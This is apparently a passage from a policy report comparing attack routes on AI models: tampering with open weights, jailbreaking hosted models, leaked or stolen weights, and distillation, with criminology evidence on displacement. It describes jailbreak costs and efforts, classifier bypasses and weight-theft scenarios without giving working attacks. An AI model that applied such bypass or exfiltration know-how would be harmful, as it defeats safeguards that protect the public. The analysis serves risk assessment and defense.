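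Excluding more data isn't enough by itself, however. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 42 times as many entries as removing only those of viruses that infect people, but at 650 million parameters it increased the loss in predicting viral proteins only about 1.6 times. Even the broadest exclusion cost less than $80 to reverse. Some of the difference that Casper and colleagues describe may come from comparing language models with biological sequence models, whose training data is already clean, compact and easy to reuse.

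### Whether an attacker would train a scientific model from scratch

Scientific models are cheap enough that an attacker could train one from scratch. Pretraining Maiwald and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model would take about 24 days on an eight-chip machine, so even extreme tamper resistance could raise an attacker's cost to at most about $19,000. For the 650-million-parameter version, the limit would be about $4,500. Only the largest biological models would cost millions of dollars to reproduce.

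Many attackers wouldn't need to pay that much, because the original ESM-2 is already public and was trained on viral proteins. In Epoch AI's survey, 58 of the 253 models fine-tuned from an existing model started from ESM-2. Making a new protein model tamper-resistant can therefore protect only what it does better than ESM-2 and other unfiltered models. That could still be a lot, since Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models.

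The usual reply is that computing was never the main obstacle. Epoch AI considers the availability and quality of data a tighter limit on biological models than computing, perhaps especially for abilities that someone could misuse. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of data. Genetic sequences are plentiful, and Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding them from their estimates because most are public. Measurements of what a sequence does are much scarcer. For their tests, Wei and colleagues assembled more than 10 million viral sequences, about 156,000 measurements of mutation effects, and only 369 records of how lethal particular flu viruses were to mice.

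If scarce data is the limit, controlling access to it may protect more than filtering a model's training data does. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this when they excluded some families of viruses from training. The model got worse mainly at those families, so it hadn't learned to predict them from the others. Access controls would do little about sequences that are already public, but they could still cover new measurements.

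The other limit is laboratory work. Someone has to turn a predicted sequence into a real protein or organism and test it, which takes skill, equipment and materials that pretraining doesn't supply. This stops most novices whether or not a scientific model has safeguards. A trained biologist with a laboratory may be able to do the work, and could probably afford another $19,000 for computing. Tamper resistance could hinder that biologist more if a future model were much better than the public ones, cost millions of dollars to train and depended on measurements that its developer hadn't published.

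## Misusing hosted closed models instead

The strongest models of late 2026 stay on their developers' computers, and anyone with an account can try to get past their safeguards without downloading anything. This route differs from tampering with an open-weight model in six ways.

| | Hosted closed model | Tampered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | Finding a way past the safeguards | Tampering, or almost nothing if someone has shared an altered copy |
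| Cost at each use | The developer's fees, plus new accounts to replace closed ones | Chips and electricity |
| Capability | The best available, if the safeguards fail completely | Usually several months behind |
| Repair | The developer can fix a weakness for all users at once | Nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded |
| Passing it on | Others can reuse the method until the developer blocks it | Others can copy the altered model and keep it |
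| Monitoring | The developer can check requests and close accounts | The developer sees nothing, though a chip-rental company knows who is paying |

### The effort of getting past the safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of malicious requests. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had found one for every system it tested. Answers obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

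The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse from one leading system. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Those two systems aren't typical of the market. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the testers often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of harm, sometimes without any jailbreak. They broke some less well-defended hosted systems about as quickly as they broke open-weight models. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break, so AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defenses.

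The best defenses improved again in 2026. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic tested it with a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, usually for a reward. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives the results. Three outside companies then tested Fable 5.1, and Anthropic published their findings in that model's *System Card* (2026) in September.

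| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier system, biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| AISI, later system, biology | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Bug bounty, Fable 5 | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on a single task |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1, hacking | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
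| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1, hacking | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 | 100 harmful and 100 borderline questions | Useful answers to two borderline questions |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. AISI recorded how long a successful attack took, while most of the 2026 figures are for how long people tried without success. The bounty's hours came from many people of varying skill, and Anthropic chose the other testers and wrote the rules on what the model may answer. Still, the difference between 10 minutes and 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is large.

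In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four companies' models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every subject tested, and $24 for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

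These estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and an expert could find many more jailbreaks for some of the models. They also measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, which may differ from its selling price. But the gap between $58 and $14,000 is too wide for these caveats to matter much. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several other models when one refuses, so the cost of the hosted route depends mainly on which sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards.

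### The break-even number of uses

Tampering costs more at the start, while a hosted model usually costs more each time. The number of uses at which the two routes cost the same is:

break-even uses = one-off cost of tampering ÷ (hosted cost per use − local cost per use)

An attacker who needs fewer uses than this saves money with the hosted model, and one who needs more saves money by tampering.

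Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!* A job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $3. The remaining figures are invented. Suppose the developer closes the attacker's account once every 50 uses, and opening another costs $50 in money and effort, which adds $1 per use. If running a comparable tampered model costs $1 per use, the hosted model costs $3 more per use. Tampering would then pay off after 67 uses if it cost $200 on an unprotected model, and after 16,667 uses if it cost $50,000 on a tamper-resistant one.

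| Attacker (invented figures) | Hosted model | Tampering, no resistance | Tampering, with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low volume, 50 uses | $200 | $250 | $50,050 |
| High volume, 100,000 uses | $400,000 | $100,200 | $150,000 |

With or without tamper resistance, the low-volume attacker uses the hosted model and the high-volume attacker tampers, though resistance costs the high-volume attacker an extra 50 cents per use. Only attackers who need between 67 and 16,667 uses switch to the hosted model. Someone who needs 5,000, for example, would pay $5,200 to use an unprotected open model but $20,000 for the hosted one, so resistance costs them $14,800.

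The formula leaves out the cost of getting past the hosted safeguards. Subtracting it from the cost of tampering before dividing corrects for this. At FAR.AI's $58 for Grok 4.5, the low-volume attacker would pay $258 for the hosted route and $250 to tamper with an unprotected model, so tamper resistance could add at most $8 before the hosted route became cheaper. At $14,000, the hosted route would cost $14,200, and resistance could add up to $13,950. Strong safeguards on hosted models therefore make tamper resistance on open ones more useful, but only if every comparable hosted model has them.

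Sometimes there is no break-even point, because the local model costs more per use than the hosted one. A lone attacker who rented the chips for Kimi K3 at $3,072 a day and ran 100 jobs a day would pay about $31 per job, compared with $4 for the hosted model. Smaller or more efficient local models can cost less per use than hosted ones. At the prices per security task that AISI measured for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the savings would cover $200 of tampering after 17 tasks.

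### Whether the attacker reaches the strongest model

Hosted models appeal to attackers mainly because they are more capable. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. An attacker who needs this level of skill can't get it from an open-weight model that trails by several months.

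But customers don't always get a hosted model's full ability. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. A smaller system called a classifier screens requests to Fable 5 and its answers, and most of Anthropic's services pass anything flagged to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of building software attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

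With safeguards off, Mythos 5 built a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. GLM-5.3 may well give more, judging by its high ranking in Z.ai's own tests. A hosted model like Fable 5 therefore has an advantage for hacking only if the user can defeat its safeguards.

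SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 56.6% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote computer, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks.

An attacker interested in biology loses less by using an open-weight model instead of a hosted closed one, and would face the strongest safeguards on the hosted model. Hosted safeguards against fraud are usually weaker, but an ordinary open model is good enough for that purpose. Hosted models therefore have no clear advantage for either attacker, except perhaps convenience.

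Because of this gap between what a model can do and what its users can get it to do, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that had no refusals. If they had tried to jailbreak the ordinary o3, a low score could have meant either that o3 lacked the knowledge or that the testers were poor at jailbreaking. Using a version without refusals removes that ambiguity and gives an upper limit on what jailbreaking o3 could achieve, since a jailbreak can't add abilities.

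In 2025, an unsafeguarded model was a reasonable stand-in for a jailbroken one, since AISI's jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate. It would be a poor stand-in for a jailbroken Fable 5. Treating Mythos 5 as the substitute available to the public would assume that ordinary attackers succeed 88.4% of the time on the Firefox test, when most would get something closer to Opus 4.8's 8.8%. A developer that used this comparison to justify releasing a strong open model would greatly understate the marginal risk.

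### Repairing a hosted model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had to repair it within days. By June 12, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to find software flaws despite its safeguards. The government banned foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

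The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

The episode also shows that a successful bypass can give an attacker little that other models don't already provide. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison applies the idea of marginal risk to jailbreaks.

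Anthropic has since built this idea into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. One of its examples is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Repairs also turn the attacker's one-off cost into a recurring one. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that finding a new jailbreak costs $14,000 and the developer blocks each one after 1,000 uses. The hosted cost then rises by $14 per use, and the break-even point for tampering with the resistant model falls from 16,667 uses to about 2,940. Unlike an altered open-weight model, a jailbreak will probably stop working sooner if it is shared, because the developer is more likely to hear about it. Anthropic now has a program for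 researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Monitoring and the attackers it catches

Monitoring makes long campaigns on a hosted service riskier than single questions. Someone may get one answer before anyone notices, but requesting 100,000 answers or repeatedly running into refusals leaves a long record that may lead the company to close the account or contact the police. A patient, well-organized attacker might therefore accept a weaker local model.

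Monitoring is far from complete, though. If a company as cautious as Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, someone whose account it closes can probably open another under a different name. Heavy users can also do a lot before the company acts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to copy Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges.

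Developers' reports of misuse are the main evidence about who misuses hosted models. Bengio and colleagues say that AI companies' security analyses describe criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Wallace and colleagues cite 2024 and 2025 reports of attackers using existing models to write phishing messages and code that exploits software flaws. Some capable attackers, including some with the skill and money to run an open model, have evidently decided that hosted services are worth the risk of exposure.

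These reports can't show which route attackers prefer. A company can report only the misuse it notices on its own service, and someone running an altered copy of GLM-5.2 at home won't appear in any developer's records. Attackers who evade detection are missing too, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless ones. A rise in reported cases could mean that more people are misusing hosted models or that companies have become better at catching them.

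## Leaked, stolen and copied models

A developer can monitor and repair a hosted model only while it controls the weights. It can lose that control through a leak, when someone it trusted with the weights passes them on, or through theft, when an outsider breaks in or an employee takes them. Without access to the weights, a competitor can also train another model on the hosted model's answers, which is usually called distillation.

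Leaked and stolen weights keep whatever safeguards the developer built into them. A model trained on another model's answers has its own weights, so it keeps far fewer of that model's safeguards.

| Safeguard | Leaked or stolen weights | Model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Kept, but easy to remove | Carries over only if the copier trains on refusals |
| Unlearning or data filtering | Kept | Depends on the model the copier started with |
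| Tamper resistance | Kept, if the developer added any | Lost |
| Filters, monitoring and account closures | Lost | Lost |

Developers who never expect to publish a model have little reason to make it tamper-resistant, so a leaked closed model would probably be as easy to tamper with as an ordinary open one. A thief inside the developer's systems might not need to tamper at all, because they could find a version without safeguards to steal. Most chat models start as base models, and OpenAI had a version of o3 without refusals for its biology tests.

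### The LLaMA and miqu leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the model spread through torrents, according to CyberScoop. Torrent users download files from one another, so removing a file from one site doesn't stop it from spreading.

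LLaMA was a base model with no refusals to remove. Stanford researchers soon fine-tuned it to create Alpaca, which followed instructions, but they withheld the weights while they consulted Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms. That advantage lasted only until that July, when Meta openly published a successor, Llama 2.

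The other leak came in January 2024, when a model called miqu appeared on 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it did better than the strongest open model of the time in most tests, and that only GPT-4 beat it in one benchmark. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked file was a compressed, watermarked copy of what Mensch called an old model, which Mistral had built from Llama 2. A watermark can help a developer identify whose copy leaked, but the developer still can't recover it.

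Mistral had finished pretraining miqu about four months before the model leaked, around the time the company released Mistral 7B. A closed model that its developer considers out of date can therefore still be better than anything attackers can download.

Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. Both models had been shared with people outside the company, so a leak needed only one person willing to post the file.

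### Who could steal a leading model

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) groups attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines five matching levels of security. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including staff of leading AI companies and national security officials. It identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report.

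Security level 1 stops only amateurs, and level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states, which may have expertise years ahead of anything public. The first version of a standard for reaching level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out only in May 2026.

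Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are at roughly security level 3. This is one blog's estimate, and outsiders can't check it because companies don't publish enough detail. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* finds no reason to think the company's plans are credible.

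If the level 3 estimate is right, the cost of obtaining a closed model's weights varies enormously between attackers.

| Attacker | Theft from a company at level 3 | After a public leak |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Out of reach | Free download |
| Criminal group | Probably out of reach | Free download |
| Leading state | Possible, at the price of a spying operation | Free download |

A state might find stealing a model worth the expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the amount spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

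Larger weight files take longer to steal, which helps the defender. A thief who could send out only one megabit per second without anyone noticing would need about 144 days to copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. A compressed copy would take less time.

A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, because publishing it would give its rivals the same advantage. The theft would therefore be of little help to a novice or a small criminal group. After a public leak, anyone could get the weights for free, though they would still have to pay for chips to run the model.

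Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more capable, so the boundaries between the classes of attacker may be shifting. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents carried out the whole attack and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered the public models on the site.

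### What thieves took in 2025 and 2026

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. The nearest case since then seems to be at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Hackers broke in twice in October 2026. For a limited number of accounts, the stolen material included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks hasn't described the unfinished models, but they were probably customers' adaptations of existing ones rather than leading models.

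Investigators blamed the first break-in on a financially motivated criminal group, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The group wanted credentials it could resell as access to AI models, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). This kind of crime has left some victims with bills of more than $100,000 in a day. One advantage of stolen access over stolen weights for a criminal is that the victim pays for the chips.

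In April 2026, an unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor, but not to its weights, according to Attack Surface AI. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which it couldn't have done if the weights had leaked.

Insiders can also steal knowledge that makes training from scratch cheaper. A US jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors alleged that the documents he took let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Training methods may be even harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse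 of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Developers often distill their own models into smaller ones. Someone else can do the same with a hosted model by sending it many requests and fine-tuning their own model on the replies. They can also have the hosted model grade their model's answers, then train their model to earn higher grades.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account of such campaigns.

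| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks that month, and Google cited one that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In September, three US agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside the original three. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

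The accusers have commercial and political reasons to emphasize the problem, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called a similar accusation that the White House made in April "pure slander". Anthropic says, however, that account data led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

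Even the largest of these campaigns couldn't replace pretraining. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 0.3% of the text in Olmo 3's main pretraining pass. At Fable 5's launch price, those tokens would cost $800,000. The copier therefore has to start with a capable model, which for an attacker without a pretraining team means an open-weight one. Such an attacker can use distillation to improve a substitute model but still has to get that model elsewhere.

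It is unclear how useful the improvement is. The White House memo said the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). It also said they don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Both could be true if the copies do well mainly on familiar tests. GLM-5.2 showed that pattern in CAISI's programming tests, though distillation isn't the only possible explanation.

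Anthropic considers models distilled from Claude "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but reports no test of this. The prediction is plausible because a model learns to refuse from examples of refusals, and someone collecting millions of answers about code will gather very few. Copiers can also choose which refusals to train on. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions so that its own models would learn to avoid censored subjects.

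Refusals limit what someone can copy from a model by training another model on its answers. If Claude won't explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, another model can't learn how from Claude's answers. Lee and colleagues' defense relies on the same limit when it trains a new model on the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning.

For biology, distillation may mostly transfer general reasoning, which could still help an attacker whose own model already has the hazardous knowledge. It may transfer hacking skills more directly, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which all the campaigns in Anthropic's account targeted in some form. Making the original model resistant to tampering would not prevent distillation, because the copier never modifies the original's weights.

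### Tamper resistance as insurance against theft

Suppose a laboratory that never publishes weights considers making its next model tamper-resistant in case the weights get out. RAND considers planning for harm after a theft important but leaves it outside the scope of its report. The laboratory can compare the cost with the expected benefit:

resistance is worth its cost if p × f × L > D

Here p is the chance that the model leaks publicly while it is still ahead of the best open models. L is the harm that attackers would do with the leaked model beyond what they could already do, and f is the fraction of that harm that resistance would prevent. D is the cost of the defense, including any sales the laboratory loses because the defense makes the model worse.

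The chance p covers only a short period, because a leaked model adds little once open models have caught up. If the laboratory expects a 4% chance of a leak per year and a six-month lead, p is about 2%. With f at 10%, which is also a guess, the harm from a leak would have to exceed these amounts:

| Defense (invented figures) | Cost, D | Harm L needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering that doesn't make the model worse | $1 million | $500 million |
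| A defense that loses 1% of $10 billion in sales | $100 million | $50 billion |

The $1 million is a plausible price for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filter cost at most about $5,800 for 550 billion tokens, so a similar filter for 100 times as much text would cost roughly $580,000.

If a leak raised the chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion by 0.05 percentage points, the expected harm would be $500 million, just enough to justify filtering. The more expensive defense would be justified only if the leak raised the chance by five percentage points, which is much harder to believe. For a company with large revenues, a small loss of quality can therefore cost far more than the computing.

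The laboratory could also spend the money on keeping the weights secure. Halving the chance of a leak would halve the expected harm, while tamper resistance in this example prevents only a tenth of it. Better security would protect the laboratory's investment and guard against theft by states, which could easily afford to undo the tamper resistance. But moving from security level 3 to level 5 is a huge project, and a laboratory that has already made the cheap improvements might find that filtering is the best use of its next million dollars.

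Filtering also covers every version built from the same pretraining run, including any without refusals. It helps even when nothing leaks, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never learned. But vetted scientists lose that knowledge too, unless the laboratory pays to pretrain another model for them.

Unless a hosted model's weights leak, a defense against fine-tuning is useful only if the laboratory lets customers fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

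The case for insurance is stronger for a developer that shares weights with selected customers, as Mistral did with miqu. Each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak, and the developer can give every recipient the resistant version. If sharing raised p from 2% to 10%, the $1 million defense would be worth buying once the harm from a leak exceeded $100 million.

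## What attackers do when one route becomes harder

The route-choice model assumes that attackers know every route and take the one that leaves them best off. Real people often stick to what they know, give up, or take months to find an alternative. There is little direct evidence of how attackers react to tamper-resistant AI models, but researchers have studied how people respond when one method becomes harder in the contexts of crime, terrorism and suicide.

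### Deterrence, displacement and marginal deterrence

Tamper resistance may lead an attacker to give up the plan as no longer worth the trouble (deterrence) or to carry on with another model or method (displacement). Criminologists classify displacement by whether the offender changes the place, time, target, method or type of crime. For example, an attacker who replaces a resistant model with a weakly safeguarded one changes method, and a terrorist group that abandons a biological weapon and builds a bomb changes the type of crime.

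Marginal deterrence is the effect of penalties on which offense a person chooses. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler pointed out that if the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker has no reason to stop at assault. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well take $5,000. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the offense to give offenders a reason to choose the lesser one. Stigler counts the expected penalty, which is roughly the punishment times the chance of receiving it, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100.

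People also use "marginal deterrence" loosely for any small extra discouragement, such as adding $300 to the cost of tampering. In Stigler's sense, that increase counts only if the cost rises with the harm the attacker intends.

Refusal training does badly by that standard. Someone who removes a model's refusals to write explicit fiction also gets a model that will discuss weapons, with no extra work. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data does better, because it creates extra work only for people who want the biology.

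By the same reasoning, developers should hesitate to refuse mildly objectionable requests, such as those for explicit fiction, because each refusal sends a few more people to altered models that refuse nothing. Mookherjee and Png (1994) similarly argued in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* that some very minor acts should be legal when authorities monitor minor and serious acts at the same rate. The comparison is loose because most people who want explicit fiction have no interest in weapons.

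Stigler also noted that the state can make a crime more expensive to commit, for example by making banknotes more complicated and so harder to counterfeit. Tamper resistance similarly makes it more expensive to remove a model's safeguards. In Stigler's account, professional criminals compare the net return from one crime with the returns from other crimes and from honest work, so a counterfeiter facing more complicated banknotes might turn to theft or get a job.

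### Crime prevention

*Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested the common criticism that crime prevention simply sends criminals elsewhere. It reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, which together contained 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and in 27% crime also fell beyond the protected targets.

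These are percentages of checks, so they don't mean that a quarter of offenders switched. Only 13 of the studies allowed a comparison of sizes. In those, when crime moved to nearby places, it tended to rise there by less than it fell at the protected site.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, breaks down 572 of the checks by type. Nearly half tested whether crime moved to another place. Only 49 tested for a change of method, the closest equivalent to switching models, and 11 of those found one. A later systematic review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon.

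Many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, and most couldn't compare displaced crime with prevented crime. Offenders may also have moved to places the data didn't cover, or to crimes that victims seldom report.

The police guide gives several reasons why people don't switch. They know only a few ways to commit crimes, they avoid unfamiliar places and methods, and even the most determined need time to learn new ones. After police closed streets and stepped up patrols at a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had done the work only because it was an easy way to make money, and gave it up.

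Some of these obstacles are much smaller for AI models. A burglar has to travel to a new neighborhood and learn its streets, but someone whose chosen model resists tampering can download another one from the same website. Both models take nearly the same skills to run. The crime studies therefore probably understate how readily people who already run open models would switch. They are a better guide to the behavior of people who have only ever used one chatbot.

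### Hijackers and metal detectors

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Before that, hijackings had averaged more than 16 a quarter worldwide.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) estimated the effects of six policies, including airport metal detectors, using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model related each type of attack to the others over time, so it could detect a rise in kidnappings that accompanied a fall in hijackings.

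Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives the main estimates for the detectors:

| Type of attack | Change per quarter |
|---|---|
| Hijackings | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage-taking | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

The two increases add up to about 19 attacks, more than the 14 hijackings prevented. Enders and Sandler also found fewer incidents involving diplomats, so this comparison doesn't give the net effect on all terrorism. The size of the fall in hijackings is also uncertain, as an earlier study by Enders and others put it at almost 11 a quarter.

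A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime research, hijackings fell by about 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined change was not statistically significant. This is consistent with attackers fully replacing hijackings with other attacks, although four of the five studies used data from the same years, so they are not fully independent.

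Terrorists reacted similarly when the United States fortified its embassies in 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the protected buildings increased. Sandler considers the new attacks more harmful to society than the ones the fortifications prevented.

Terrorist groups probably switched so fully because they had strong motives, transferable skills and many other targets. Kidnapping also gave them much of what hijacking did, such as publicity and hostages to bargain with. An attacker who wants a capable model without safeguards is in a similar position when another open model is almost as good.

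The terrorists also adapted by replacing metal guns with plastic ones and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, neither of which set off the detectors. Sandler notes that news reports let other groups copy these ideas. Tampering methods spread the same way, since one published technique can let anyone defeat a defense.

### Suicide and the gas supply

In the early 1960s, the gas British homes used for cooking and heating contained carbon monoxide, and it accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. Ministers later gave Parliament annual suicide figures for England and Wales. Hansard, the official record, printed the 1964 figures in one answer and the provisional 1974 figures in another.

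| Suicides in England and Wales | 1964 | 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By domestic gas | 2,089 | 50 | 2,039 fewer |
| By all other methods | 3,403 | 3,841 | 438 more |
| Total | 5,492 | 3,891 | 1,601 fewer |

The total fell by 29%. If all 438 extra deaths by other methods were people who would otherwise have used gas, about one in five people who would have used gas switched. The true share could be higher, because suicide by other methods might otherwise have become rarer.

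Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age group and both sexes as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. He argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organizations could have produced this pattern. He also found that suicide by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups.

The official figures on the British gas case support the claim that most people didn't switch to another method. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) made a stronger claim, presenting the case as the clearest demonstration so far that blocking an opportunity doesn't lead to displacement, even for deeply motivated acts. *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel) re-examined the years 1950 to 1975 and found that an increase in fatal overdoses partly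 offset the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men. The benefit was greatest among older men.

Switching also depended on whether a substitute was available. When American suppliers removed the poison from domestic gas in the 1950s, rising car ownership was giving people access to another method of suicide. Men switched to it but women did not, according to *The Effects of Detoxification of Domestic Gas on Suicide* (1990).

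Even people with a very strong motive often don't look for an alternative. But a suicidal crisis may pass within hours, while someone planning a fraud or a weapon can spend weeks looking for another model, so the gas figures are probably most relevant to people who misuse AI on impulse.

### Which models criminals choose

The direct evidence on AI misuse shows which tools criminals use, but little about what they tried first. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich into new versions of WormGPT, a chat service for criminals. One version ran on Grok, a hosted model from xAI, and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, so neither seller had needed to train a model from scratch.

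xAI could have cut off the Grok version by closing the account if it had noticed, but nobody could cut off the Mixtral version that way. Sellers in the same market were using both routes at once, so blocking one would have left the other available.

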